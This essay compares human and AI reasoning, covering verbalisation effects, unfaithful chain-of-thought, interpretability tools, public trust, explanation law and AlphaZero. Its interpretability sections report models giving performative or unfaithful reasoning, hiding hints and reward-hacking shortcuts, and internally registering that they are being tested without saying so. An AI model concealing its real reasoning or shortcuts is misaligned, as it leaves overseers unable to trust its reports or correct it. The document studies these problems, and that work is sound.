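People do worse at some tasks when they put their thoughts into words, as in the experiments on describing faces. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same tasks are harder for language models that reason step by step.

One task used strings of letters that followed hidden rules. People can often learn to tell which new strings fit without being able to state the rules, and trying to work the rules out can make them worse at it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points when it reasoned before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons at length, scored 36 points lower than GPT-4o answering directly, but they are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

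In a second task, models had to match two photographs of the same person's face, and all six models tested did worse when they reasoned. In a third, models had to learn labels for a set of objects, most of which followed a simple rule, with some exceptions. GPT-4o needed more than four times as many passes through the examples when it reasoned. People who try to explain such labels also tend to hold on to the simple rule and are slow to learn the exceptions.

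Liu and colleagues also tried three other tasks on which thinking harms people, and reasoning generally did not harm the models on these. One task required people to combine more facts about several apartments than they could keep in mind. A language model doesn't have that problem because its input contains the whole list. An engineer can therefore use psychology to find tasks where reasoning might harm a model, but has to test the model to find out whether it does.

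GPT-4o and o1-preview are also two years old, and current models are far more capable, so we can infer little about them from the size of these losses. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model will decide better if it deliberates. Spotting a sick infant from a cluster of small signs may be more like the task with the letter strings than like a logic puzzle. A hospital can test whether written reasoning helps by running a model on the same past cases with and without it, then comparing both sets of answers with what happened to the patients.

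### How far models resemble people who make up reasons

The model that described Messi as a basketball player behaved much like the people who explained why they had picked a photograph they had actually rejected. In both experiments, researchers secretly changed the choice and got a fluent explanation of the new one. The hints that models didn't mention resemble the position of the stockings, which influenced shoppers who gave other reasons for their choices.

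The causes may differ, though. Nisbett and Wilson traced people's mistaken reasons to guesses about plausible causes. Boppana and colleagues suggest instead that models write uninformative reasoning because their training mainly rewards correct answers. Training rewards a model for staying on topic and getting facts right, but offers little reward for stating early on that it has settled on an answer. On this view, performative reasoning comes from a missing incentive, which a developer might be able to supply through training. Google's accident shows how easily such an attempt could backfire.

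An expert usually explains a decision after making it, so the explanation can't have influenced the decision. A model writes its chain of thought first and takes it as input when producing the answer, so the text could influence the answer. An expert thinking aloud is a closer comparison, but thinking aloud doesn't seem to change how people reason, whereas on hard problems a model's text is part of how it gets the answer.

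Experimenters can also delete half of a model's reasoning, change one fact about the patient, and run the case again a thousand times, with the model having no memory of earlier attempts. They can't do this with a nurse, who would remember the first judgment and be influenced by it.

### Looking inside the model

Brain scans like those of the neurologists in van den Berg's study show only roughly what an expert's brain is doing, but researchers can record and change any activation in a language model. This let Cox and colleagues test whether the model's early answer affected its final one, which nobody could do with a nurse's first impression.

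Recording the activations is much easier than understanding them. A probe detects only what researchers have trained it to detect, and it can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't know whether the features their probes detected help cause the models to rationalise.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that researchers can use without specifying in advance what to look for. One language model turns a set of activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activations. When Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it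 revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, though the model hadn't written this.

The tool uses one model's text to explain another model's activations, so its descriptions could also be unfaithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful, or even ones that make sense to a person. They checked their main examples with other methods. Still, researchers can test a description by reconstructing the activations from it and comparing them with the originals. They can't test an expert's account of a decision this way, because nobody can rebuild a nurse's state of mind from her explanation.

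Researchers disagree about how much they will eventually understand about neural networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's individual units, its neurons, are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, and estimates that in one open model about 90 percent of these cases have one main job and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how billions of connections combine to produce a particular diagnosis.

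Cammarata and most of the *Reasoning Theater* researchers work at Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models and so has a commercial interest in how well inspection works. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it. Such probes might catch the shortcuts that a model like Google's no longer mentions.

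The large developers have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering models towards more immediate safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult but translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

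Inspecting a model's internals therefore can't yet show that its written reasons are the ones that produced its decision, as cognitively aligned AI would require. But a hospital can check particular claims without looking inside the model, using the test that Keswani and colleagues suggest for people's stated reasons. If the model's written reasoning gives the patient's family history as the reason for recommending a drug, an engineer can remove that fact and run the case again. If the recommendation changes, that is good evidence that the family history mattered. An unchanged recommendation is harder to interpret, because the patient's cholesterol might have been enough to justify the drug by itself.

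## Trust, explanation and justification

People may want three different things from a machine that makes a high-stakes decision: a result they are willing to accept, a true account of how the machine reached it, and good grounds for it. A hospital can provide some of these without the others. Suppose a physician gives a kidney to the patient who has waited longest, but picks him because he looks like her brother. The hospital's policy puts waiting time first, so there are good grounds for the decision, and the other patients' families may accept it, though they would be appalled to learn how she made it.

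An explanation here describes the process that produced a decision. A justification gives grounds that make the decision right, whether or not anyone relied on them at the time. When people say a machine should be able to give reasons for its decisions, they could mean either. If they need only a justification, nobody has to find out what the nurse noticed about her patient, and it matters much less that experts often reconstruct their reasons afterwards. If they need a true explanation, it isn't enough for a system to have learned to give the experts' reasons.

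### What people say they want

Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans about three imaginary kinds of AI and told them to assume that all three were equally accurate:

- **Process-Hidden AI** could not accurately say how it reached its output.
- **Machine-Reasoning AI** explained itself accurately, but its reasoning could "feel unfamiliar or foreign to human ways of thinking".
- **Human-Reasoning AI** explained itself accurately and reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would.

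About 87 percent could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like kind. But when asked about 16 specific uses, a statistically clear majority chose it for only five, including advice on moral dilemmas, allocating scarce medical resources, bail decisions and choosing military targets. People leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, analysing investment risk and spotting credit card fraud, and towards Process-Hidden AI for scheduling meetings and predicting the weather.

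High stakes alone don't explain this list, since a bad investment can ruin someone. The uses where most people wanted human-like reasoning mostly involve judging what is fair or right. People cared less about how a machine reasons when later events would show whether it was correct, as with weather forecasts.

The wording probably favored the human-like option, since "thoughtful" and "informed" sound more positive than "foreign". The description also doesn't mention the respondent's own way of thinking, so these answers are stronger evidence that people want humanlike reasoning than that they want an AI to reason as they do. More specific questions about self-driving cars and kidney allocation test the second preference more directly. Over a quarter of respondents called it essential that the AI make decisions much as they would "with sufficient time and information", and another quarter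 called it very desirable. But some of them may have been thinking of the AI's verdicts rather than its reasoning.

Respondents also rated how much each of five qualities would raise their trust in an AI, both in low-stakes and in high-stakes situations. Keswani and colleagues treat the ratings as a 0-to-5 scale.

| Quality of the AI | How much higher people rated it when stakes were high |
|---|---|
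| Gives a clear, easily understood explanation | 0.80 |
| Corrects errors and biases the user would be prone to | 0.76 |
| Is highly accurate and reliable | 0.65 |
| Lets the user adjust how it decides | 0.55 |
| Decides in a similar way to the user | 0.37 |

Deciding as the user would mattered more when the stakes were high, but its importance rose less than that of any of the other four. People also wanted the AI to correct mistakes they would make themselves. The AI can do both only if it decides as they would at their best, as the phrase about sufficient time and information suggests.

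When respondents ranked six AI systems for life-and-death decisions, most gave first place to one that reasoned like a human, was easy to understand, and could be modified by them. A human-like AI that they could not modify came second, ahead of a machine-like one that they could. All three were easy to understand, so people don't seem to want human-like reasoning only because it is easier to follow.

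A hospital can't learn from these findings how much accuracy people would give up for a human-like system, because the researchers told everyone that the systems were equally accurate. A patient who prefers the human-like system when accuracy is equal might change her mind if she learned that the other one misses half as many infections.

### Whether people are right to trust deliberation

People seem to picture a thoughtful person as someone who reasons slowly, although experts' quick judgements are human reasoning too. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) report 13 studies comparing ratings of intuition and deliberation. Eleven used human participants, who read short profiles of people solving complex problems. One profile describes someone who follows their intuition, spends little time or effort, and is very accurate. Another describes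 someone who is just as accurate but reflects deeply and spends a lot of time and effort. In most of the studies, participants rated each person's reasoning ability and intelligence, and how far they would follow that person's advice.

Participants rated the deliberative person higher in every study, even when both people were very accurate or both very inaccurate. The gap was widest when the profiles omitted accuracy, so part of the preference probably comes from assuming that careful thinkers get more answers right. But some of it remained when participants read that both people had scored exactly 95 percent. The preference also held in France and India, and when the profile stressed that the intuitive person didn't *need* to spend much time.

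In one study, participants could also win £1 by betting on which of four people would solve a problem. About 77 percent bet on the accurate deliberator and 22 percent on the accurate intuitive thinker. Although money was at stake, this is not strong evidence of conviction, because if the two are equally accurate, the choice between them doesn't affect a participant's expected winnings. The profiles also gave accuracy only as "very high", so participants could have assumed that the deliberator was slightly more accurate.

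A preference for deliberation would be evidence about reliability if people had learned it by watching deliberators succeed more often. But participants in these studies already knew how accurate each person had been. Once we know that two people get 95 percent of such problems right, knowing their speed doesn't help us predict how well they do on that kind of problem. Speed could still matter for new kinds of problem. Experts who rely on familiar cues often do badly when the context changes, and someone might reasonably expect a careful thinker to cope better.

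Participants probably weren't reasoning that way. In the hardest version, they had 5.5 seconds to read and rate each profile while remembering a pattern of crosses, and they still preferred the deliberator. De Neys and Raoelison conclude that the preference is itself largely intuitive and call it a folk belief. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave much the same ratings as people did, presumably because the belief is common in the text they were trained on. *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2026) found the same preference among 241 people, including those who are intuitive thinkers themselves.

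Telling doctors to slow down made little difference to their accuracy, so the folk belief that slower decisions are more accurate is a poor guide in their case. A hospital can learn from these studies which kind of AI patients will accept, but it will need other evidence to determine which kind is right more often.

A developer could exploit people's trust in deliberation by having a system copy experts' quick verdicts and then display several paragraphs of careful weighing. People would trust the system more, though it would be no more accurate. De Neys and Raoelison warn of this risk for both human and AI advisers. It could also arise without bad intentions, since DeepSeek-R1 has already written at length about questions when it had settled on an answer at the start.

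People don't always admire deliberation, however. Oktar and Lombrozo, in *Deciding to be Authentic*, found that people favour intuition for decisions that should express someone's true self. They also describe an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. The administrator saved the boy in both versions, but readers were more outraged when the decision had taken long thought. They apparently took the hesitation as a sign that the administrator had been tempted by the money. A machine that set out such a comparison in writing might provoke the same anger, even if its reasoning were sound. People may not react that way to a choice between two kidney patients, which sets one life against another rather than against money. Keswani's respondents mostly wanted human-like reasoning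 for that choice.

### Handing over the decision

Asking a machine for advice is a smaller step than letting it act. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied both steps with 121 people from the US and the UK. They first measured each person's values with a questionnaire. Each person then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation, with replies from three AI advisers. For someone who put kindness above achievement, the replies to that dilemma might be:

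- Go, because being there shows that you care. This adviser shares the person's values and recommends the choice they favour.
- Go, because it will strengthen your reputation. This one recommends the same choice for reasons the person cares less about.
- Stay home, because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself. This one argues from the person's values for the opposite choice.

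When people chose whom to ask for advice, 40 percent of their picks were advisers who shared their values but recommended the opposite choice. Another 31 percent were advisers who shared their values and recommended the same choice, and 29 percent were advisers who recommended the same choice but had different values. Perhaps people who ask for advice want to hear the best case against their plan from someone who cares about the same things.

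The preference disappeared when people considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. People also became less willing to use any adviser as it gained more control. They refused all three advisers 12 percent of the time for consultation, 27 percent for drafting a message they could edit, and 38 percent for acting on their behalf. Those who did let an adviser act chose the three about equally often. In this study, people did not always let an adviser act for them, even when it shared their values or reasons.

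Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire which choice each person's values favoured, but didn't ask what the person would do. Some people may therefore have agreed with the adviser who was meant to disagree with them. The dilemmas were also mild, and participants judged the advisers' stated reasons with no way to know whether those reasons had produced the advice.

Research on military triage deals with graver decisions, about whom medics should treat first when they can't treat everyone at once. In the Moment, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, funds work on whether people are more willing to delegate such decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. According to Keswani and colleagues, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (Summerville, de Visser and colleagues, 2025) found that both online volunteers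 and experts in military triage were more likely to trust and delegate to an AI that they perceived as deciding the way they would.

In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested separately how explanations and matching decisions affect trust. They asked 263 civilians with no medical training to choose between casualties, then showed them the choices that a simulated decision-maker had made in similar cases. When its choice matched the participant's, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Leaving out the explanation seemed to lower trust, but that effect could easily have been chance (p = 0.10).

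The study by Smith and colleagues doesn't really show whether explanations helped more when people agreed or disagreed with the decision. They say that explanations helped most when people already agreed, but leaving out the explanation, compared with hiding it behind a button, lowered the odds of a higher rating by about a third among people who disagreed and by about a tenth among people who agreed. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

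"Alignment" in that experiment meant only that the machine made the same choice as the person, so a system that copied people's verdicts by any means would have earned the same trust. Summerville's experts, who trusted an AI that seemed to decide as they would, were relying on an impression that could be wrong. The same problem applies to a study of dermatologists cited by Keswani and colleagues, in which trust in a melanoma-diagnosis program rose with the overlap between its explanations and the doctor's own. A doctor may therefore trust the program most when both are making the same mistake.

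In a study by Borders, Leung and Condon (2025), described by Keswani and colleagues, medics would delegate to a colleague who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, as long as it was within a professionally acceptable range. But medics who ignored group membership when treating casualties were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who put their own side first. If they feel the same about machines, an engineer can tolerate differences in how much weight a system gives to legitimate considerations, but has to make sure that it gives no weight to forbidden ones. The system's verdicts alone may not show whether it does, because a system that favours its own side will often choose the same casualty as one that goes by the severity of the wounds.

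Better evidence may come from an October 2025 trial with British military medics. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, describes the trial but gives no results. Researchers first measured the medics' priorities, then showed them decisions made by a "medic" who either shared those priorities or didn't. The participants chose whether to delegate to this "medic", and learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

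Even a clear result would only show whom medics are willing to trust, and they could be wrong. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* sets out when delegation is rational, which depends on how far the agent shares your values, how accurate its beliefs are, and what it can do that you can't. It is rational to trust an agent with every problem only if it shares your values almost perfectly. But for one particular kind of problem, it can be rational to delegate to an agent with noticeably different values if it is accurate enough. A medic might therefore do better to hand some decisions to a machine they dislike.

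### The argument for true reasons

People can accept a bad decision, so many critics of opaque AI think that acceptance is not enough when lives are at stake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a right to challenge a decision that could ruin or end their lives, and to have someone correct it if it rests on bad grounds.
2. They can't do that unless they know what it rests on.
3. A justification that someone writes without regard to how the decision came about may leave those grounds out.
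4. So whoever makes the decision owes them a true explanation, and a justification can't take its place.

People may not need to know the grounds of a decision to get it corrected. A patient who is denied a kidney could ask a panel to decide the case afresh. If the panel reaches the same result for good reasons, the patient has had a fair decision, however the first physician decided.

But a fresh decision doesn't always remedy the original wrong. A defendant jailed because of his race has a complaint even if a fairer judge would have jailed him too. A fresh decision also corrects only one case. If a doctor refuses a cholesterol drug to smokers because he sees no reason to help people who won't help themselves, a panel could overrule him for one patient, but he would go on refusing others. If the hospital knows his real reason, it can change the policy.

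The philosopher Alex John London objects in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine doesn't meet this standard itself. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies moods. Doctors were right to prescribe both drugs if the evidence showed the drugs worked. London thinks hospitals should judge diagnostic software the same way and not give up accuracy for explanations. The trial of CONCERN, the system that learns from nurses' charting, fits this view. Fewer patients died, and a hospital could reasonably adopt the system on that evidence without knowing why it raises any particular alarm.

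The drugs London discusses have no known mechanism, but doctors can still explain why they prescribe them. For example, a doctor can say that she prescribed lithium because the patient has bipolar disorder and trials found that it helps. If she acts on an unexplained alarm, she can say only that the alarm is usually right. That may justify acting on it, but it doesn't give the patient a reason they can check against their own case.

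A statistical model can also fail in a new setting in ways that a drug usually doesn't. A model of Hogarth's typhoid physician, for example, would have failed wherever doctors washed their hands. Hospitals could have retested the model in each new setting, but testing takes time, and they would have found the problem sooner if they had known what the model relied on.

The main limit of London's argument is that it applies only where there is an outcome to measure. A trial can show whether an alarm saves lives, but choosing which of two patients gets a kidney is partly a question of fairness. No record of success could justify a machine's answer to that question, so people would have to be able to examine the reasons for it.

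### Holding machines to a higher standard

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics demand more of machines than of people. When a judge explains a sentence, we expect reasons, not a description of the judge's brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think that if such explanations are good enough from people, they should be good enough from machines.

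The evidence on experts strengthens the argument against demanding better explanations from AI than we accept from people. The general practitioners whom Evans studied claimed to weigh many facts that had no clear effect on their prescribing, and patients accept such accounts from doctors every day. But we could also conclude that patients should expect more from doctors, since a standard can be right even if people fall short of it.

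Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) reply, in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, that a double standard is sometimes right, and apply their argument to automated transport. There are several practical reasons to agree. We know a good deal about how people go wrong, so a hospital can guess that a nurse will miss more at the end of a double shift, but it may have no idea what will cause a neural network to make mistakes. A flaw in a widely used model also affects patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's odd habit affects only that doctor's patients. Finally, it is easier to find out why a machine made a decision, because an engineer can change one fact and run the case again, and it is reasonable to ask for a fuller explanation where one is available.

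People answer for their decisions in ways that a machine can't. A medical board can question a doctor, and a doctor who has caused harm may lose their licence. The people who built a machine or chose to use it are responsible for its decisions, and they can hardly meet that responsibility without knowing something about how it works.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) rejects the supposed choice between accuracy and explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that a model simple enough for people to read is often as accurate as an opaque one, at least when the data consist of well-chosen facts. One example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Three rules do about as well. They predict another arrest within two years if the defendant is:

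- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences; or
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

Rudin also distrusts explanations that engineers add to an opaque model afterwards. If such an explanation matched the model in every case, the court could use it instead of the model. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong, and a defendant can't tell when.

Keswani and colleagues similarly argue that cognitively aligned AI need not, in principle, be less accurate. Cousins's two-stage model gives them some support, since it predicted people's kidney choices about as well as its rivals. The argument is weaker for scans and free text, where large neural networks are the most accurate systems and no readable model matches them.

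Rudin's three rules also show that a true explanation of a decision doesn't settle whether the decision is justified. Anyone can see that the rules count being a young man against a defendant, so the defendant's lawyer knows to ask whether a court should do that.

Rudin's proposal doesn't require the rules to resemble a judge's reasoning. The argument for true reasons therefore supports a machine that reports its own process accurately. Cognitive alignment also requires that process to be human-like, and the case for this has to rest on something else, such as what people will accept, or the idea that they understand an explanation more easily when its reasoning is familiar. That idea is plausible, but Keswani and colleagues say nobody has tested it directly.

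### What the law requires

European law already gives some people a right to know how a machine reached a decision about them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too poor. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). The court ruled that the explanation must allow the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

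The ruling entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, according to a passage quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. A plausible justification written afterwards would not satisfy this. But a company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025* explains, and where trade secrets are involved, a court or regulator can examine them in private. The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which an engineer can find out even for an opaque model.

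This right comes from the EU's data protection law and covers fully automated decisions with serious effects. It probably doesn't cover a decision by a doctor who treats a program's output as one opinion among several. However, the same court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The right might therefore apply in a hospital where doctors nearly always follow the program.

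Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of AI in listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. When such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation using the system must explain the AI's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation must therefore describe part of the actual decision process, but the article doesn't clearly require it to explain how the AI arrived at its output. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under a different list, to which Article 86 doesn't apply.

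Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for the listed uses to as late as December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the one the proposal dealt with. But the chapter it dealt with also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a postponement would leave room to argue about when the right to an explanation begins.

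American law on clinical software is closer to requiring adequate grounds for a recommendation than to requiring an account of how the program reached it. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals from regulation as medical devices. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so needn't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on such programs in January 2026, but it can only interpret that condition, not remove it. A doctor must be able to check whether the recommendation is sound, which is possible if the program presents the relevant facts and medical evidence. The statute doesn't say that the program must have used those facts to produce the recommendation, although the FDA also wants developers to describe the program's logic and data in plain language.

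The condition is a requirement only for exemption, so a developer can still sell software that doesn't meet it if the FDA regulates the software as a device. The FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption, partly because a clinician in a hurry can't properly review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm that copied the nurses' sense that a patient was about to collapse would therefore be regulated as a device. Its maker would have to convince the FDA that it was safe and effective, but could do so without showing what the nurses had noticed.

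## Learning from outcomes, and checking fast judgements with slow ones

Engineers don't have to choose between copying an expert's intuition and copying an expert's deliberation. They can train a model on what happened to patients instead of on what doctors thought. They can also use a fast process to suggest answers and a slow one to test them, as Klein's fire commanders did. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learns from the results of its games and checks its fast judgements with a slower search, and it plays better than any person. But many high-stakes decisions don't have a clear result like that of a chess game.

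### A model trained on patients' pain

Doctors usually grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale. Black and low-income patients often report more pain than other patients with the same grade, so some researchers suspected that the extra pain came from outside the knee, perhaps from stress. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how the computer scientist Jure Leskovec and colleagues tested this idea. A model trained to reproduce the doctors' grades would have missed whatever the doctors missed, so the team trained its model to predict how much pain each patient reported.

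The researchers trained the network on X-rays of 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. They also trained it to predict 19 features that can appear on such X-rays, so it learned something from radiology, but its main target came from the patients' own reports.

*Assessing Pain Research* notes that the model predicted reported pain 61 percent better than the standard measures did. The model's predictions explained 43 percent of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9 percent for radiologists' grades. Much of that gap seems to come from problems in the knee that the grades did not capture.

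Leskovec says that if the pain were not in the knee, even AI would have failed to predict it. That goes a little too far, because an X-ray may also contain traces of a patient's age or weight, which can be correlated with pain without showing what causes it. But the result is strong evidence that the standard grade leaves something out. Doctors developed that grade in the 1950s, using a group of patients who were not very diverse.

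The omission matters because patients with low grades may not qualify for a knee replacement, and doctors more often give them opioids instead. An engineer couldn't have fixed this by interviewing radiologists, who didn't know about the missing patterns. The model doesn't fully explain these patterns either. It can produce a heat map of the parts of the knee most affected by pain, but the map doesn't show what is wrong with them.

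### AI and physicians in 2026

AI systems now match or beat physicians in several demanding tests of diagnosis. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients in Boston. They graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to hospital (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The model was right or close to right in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) released an early version of the study more than a year before, so today's models would probably do better.

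Microsoft has tested a system on harder cases. It diagnosed 83 percent of them, according to *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026), and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes Microsoft's benchmark, which uses 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. The physician or AI begins with a short summary and learns each further finding only by asking for it. The score also accounts for the cost of tests and visits.

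This is a better test of diagnosis than a written case in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. But a general physician would normally send such an unusual patient to a specialist, so doing better than generalists doesn't show that the system does better than the specialists who would treat the patient.

Stanford Medicine (2026) warns that many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled tests, which lack the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care. The emergency study partly answers this criticism because it used real records, but hospital staff had already examined the patients and written down what they noticed. Neither test shows that a machine would have noticed that a patient was not "present in her eyes".

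The success of these systems shows that a machine limited to reproducing the average physician's diagnoses would do worse than AI already can. It isn't specific evidence for training on patients' outcomes, because the systems are built on language models, which learn largely from text that people wrote.

### Decisions that no outcome can settle

A model trained on outcomes is only as good as the outcome that engineers choose. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* mentions research which found that using health costs as a measure in an algorithm for allocating health resources could disadvantage Black patients. Costs are easy to record, but a very ill patient who has trouble getting care may cost little. A hospital can correct this by measuring illness more directly.

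Who should get a kidney is partly a question of fairness, so better measurement wouldn't settle it. A hospital that trains a model to choose the patient who will gain the most years of life has already decided that time on the waiting list doesn't count.

A court can find out whether a prisoner reoffends after release, but no later event shows whether a four-year sentence was just. A model trained on reoffending might greatly help a judge who cares only about preventing crime, but a judge who also wants the sentence to fit the offence needs a view about what people deserve.

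In triage, medics can at least see who survived, but nobody can see who would have survived if the medics had treated the casualties in a different order. Statisticians could estimate this from many similar casualties, but the medic would still have to decide whether a small chance of saving two people is worth more than a large chance of saving one.

### How AlphaZero joins fast and slow judgement

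Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero learned chess from nothing but the rules. It chooses a move in four steps:

1. A neural network takes the position and gives a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of the game's result (v), where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.
2. A search plays out a line of moves in simulation. It favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, and have had few tries.
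3. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update its estimate of every move that led there.
4. After many such simulations, the program chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to capturing a pawn and 0.05 to a quiet king move. The search mostly follows the capture at first, then finds that it loses the queen. The capture's estimated value falls, and the search tries other moves, including the king move. If the king move holds up, the program plays it despite its low initial probability.

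The network learns from these searches. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Here z is how the game actually ended, and π records what share of its tries the search gave to each move. The first part of the formula is large when the network misjudges who will win. The second is large when it gives a low probability to moves that the search came to prefer.

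Training therefore turns the results of slow search into fast impressions, which give the next search a better starting point. De Neys suggests that people's reasoning similarly becomes automatic with practice.

In a 100-game match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, 28 times and drew the other 72 games. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its neural network picked out promising moves well enough that the search could skip most of the others.

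### Chess without search

Search adds a great deal even to excellent intuition. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas, with and without search. They ran a tournament between the programs and calculated Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means a player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

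| Program | Using only the network's move probabilities | Using only its estimates of positions | With search (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

With search, each program has an expected score of over 90 percent against the better of its two versions without search. But Leela without search was nearly as strong as AlphaZero with it. The comparison is rough because the programs differ in other ways, but it suggests that better intuition can make up for a lot of missing deliberation.

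Ruoss and colleagues also built a network that never searches. They took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish score every legal move in each position, and trained the network to predict the scores. To play, it picks the move with the highest predicted score. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people.

The network's rating against other programs online was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. People tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, ratings against people and programs may not be comparable, and the network sometimes makes tactical mistakes that programs may punish more severely. In the tournament, the version of Stockfish that had rated the moves had a rating of 2711 to the network's 2299, so the fast copy kept much of the slow process's skill but not all of it.

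Their experiments also show how much information is lost when only the final choice is recorded. A small version of the network solved 83 percent of chess puzzles when trained on Stockfish's rating of every legal move, but 66 percent when trained only on which move Stockfish rated best. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the amount of data, since a position with 30 legal moves provides 30 ratings but only one best move. Similarly, a hospital's records show which treatment a doctor chose, but not how good the doctor thought the others were.

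Later networks play even better without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks by Leela's developers that outperform Ruoss's at a similar size and need less computation. In one position, one of these networks found the only move that saved the game and correctly judged the position a draw. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, another of Leela's networks, which also plays at grandmaster level without search.

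The best programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, on a different scale from the tournament's. A developer who needs the strongest possible play still wants both fast judgement and search.

### Where the likeness to fire commanders ends

AlphaZero resembles the commander on the overpass, who thought of a harness, imagined using it and rejected it. Both start from a few promising options and test them by working out what would happen. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's selective search as arguably more "human-like" than Stockfish's.

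But the commander considered one option at a time and took the first that seemed to work. AlphaZero keeps returning to several moves and compares them, which is closer to what Klein expected fire commanders to do but mostly didn't find. It has time to do this because a computer can run hundreds of simulations before its time runs out.

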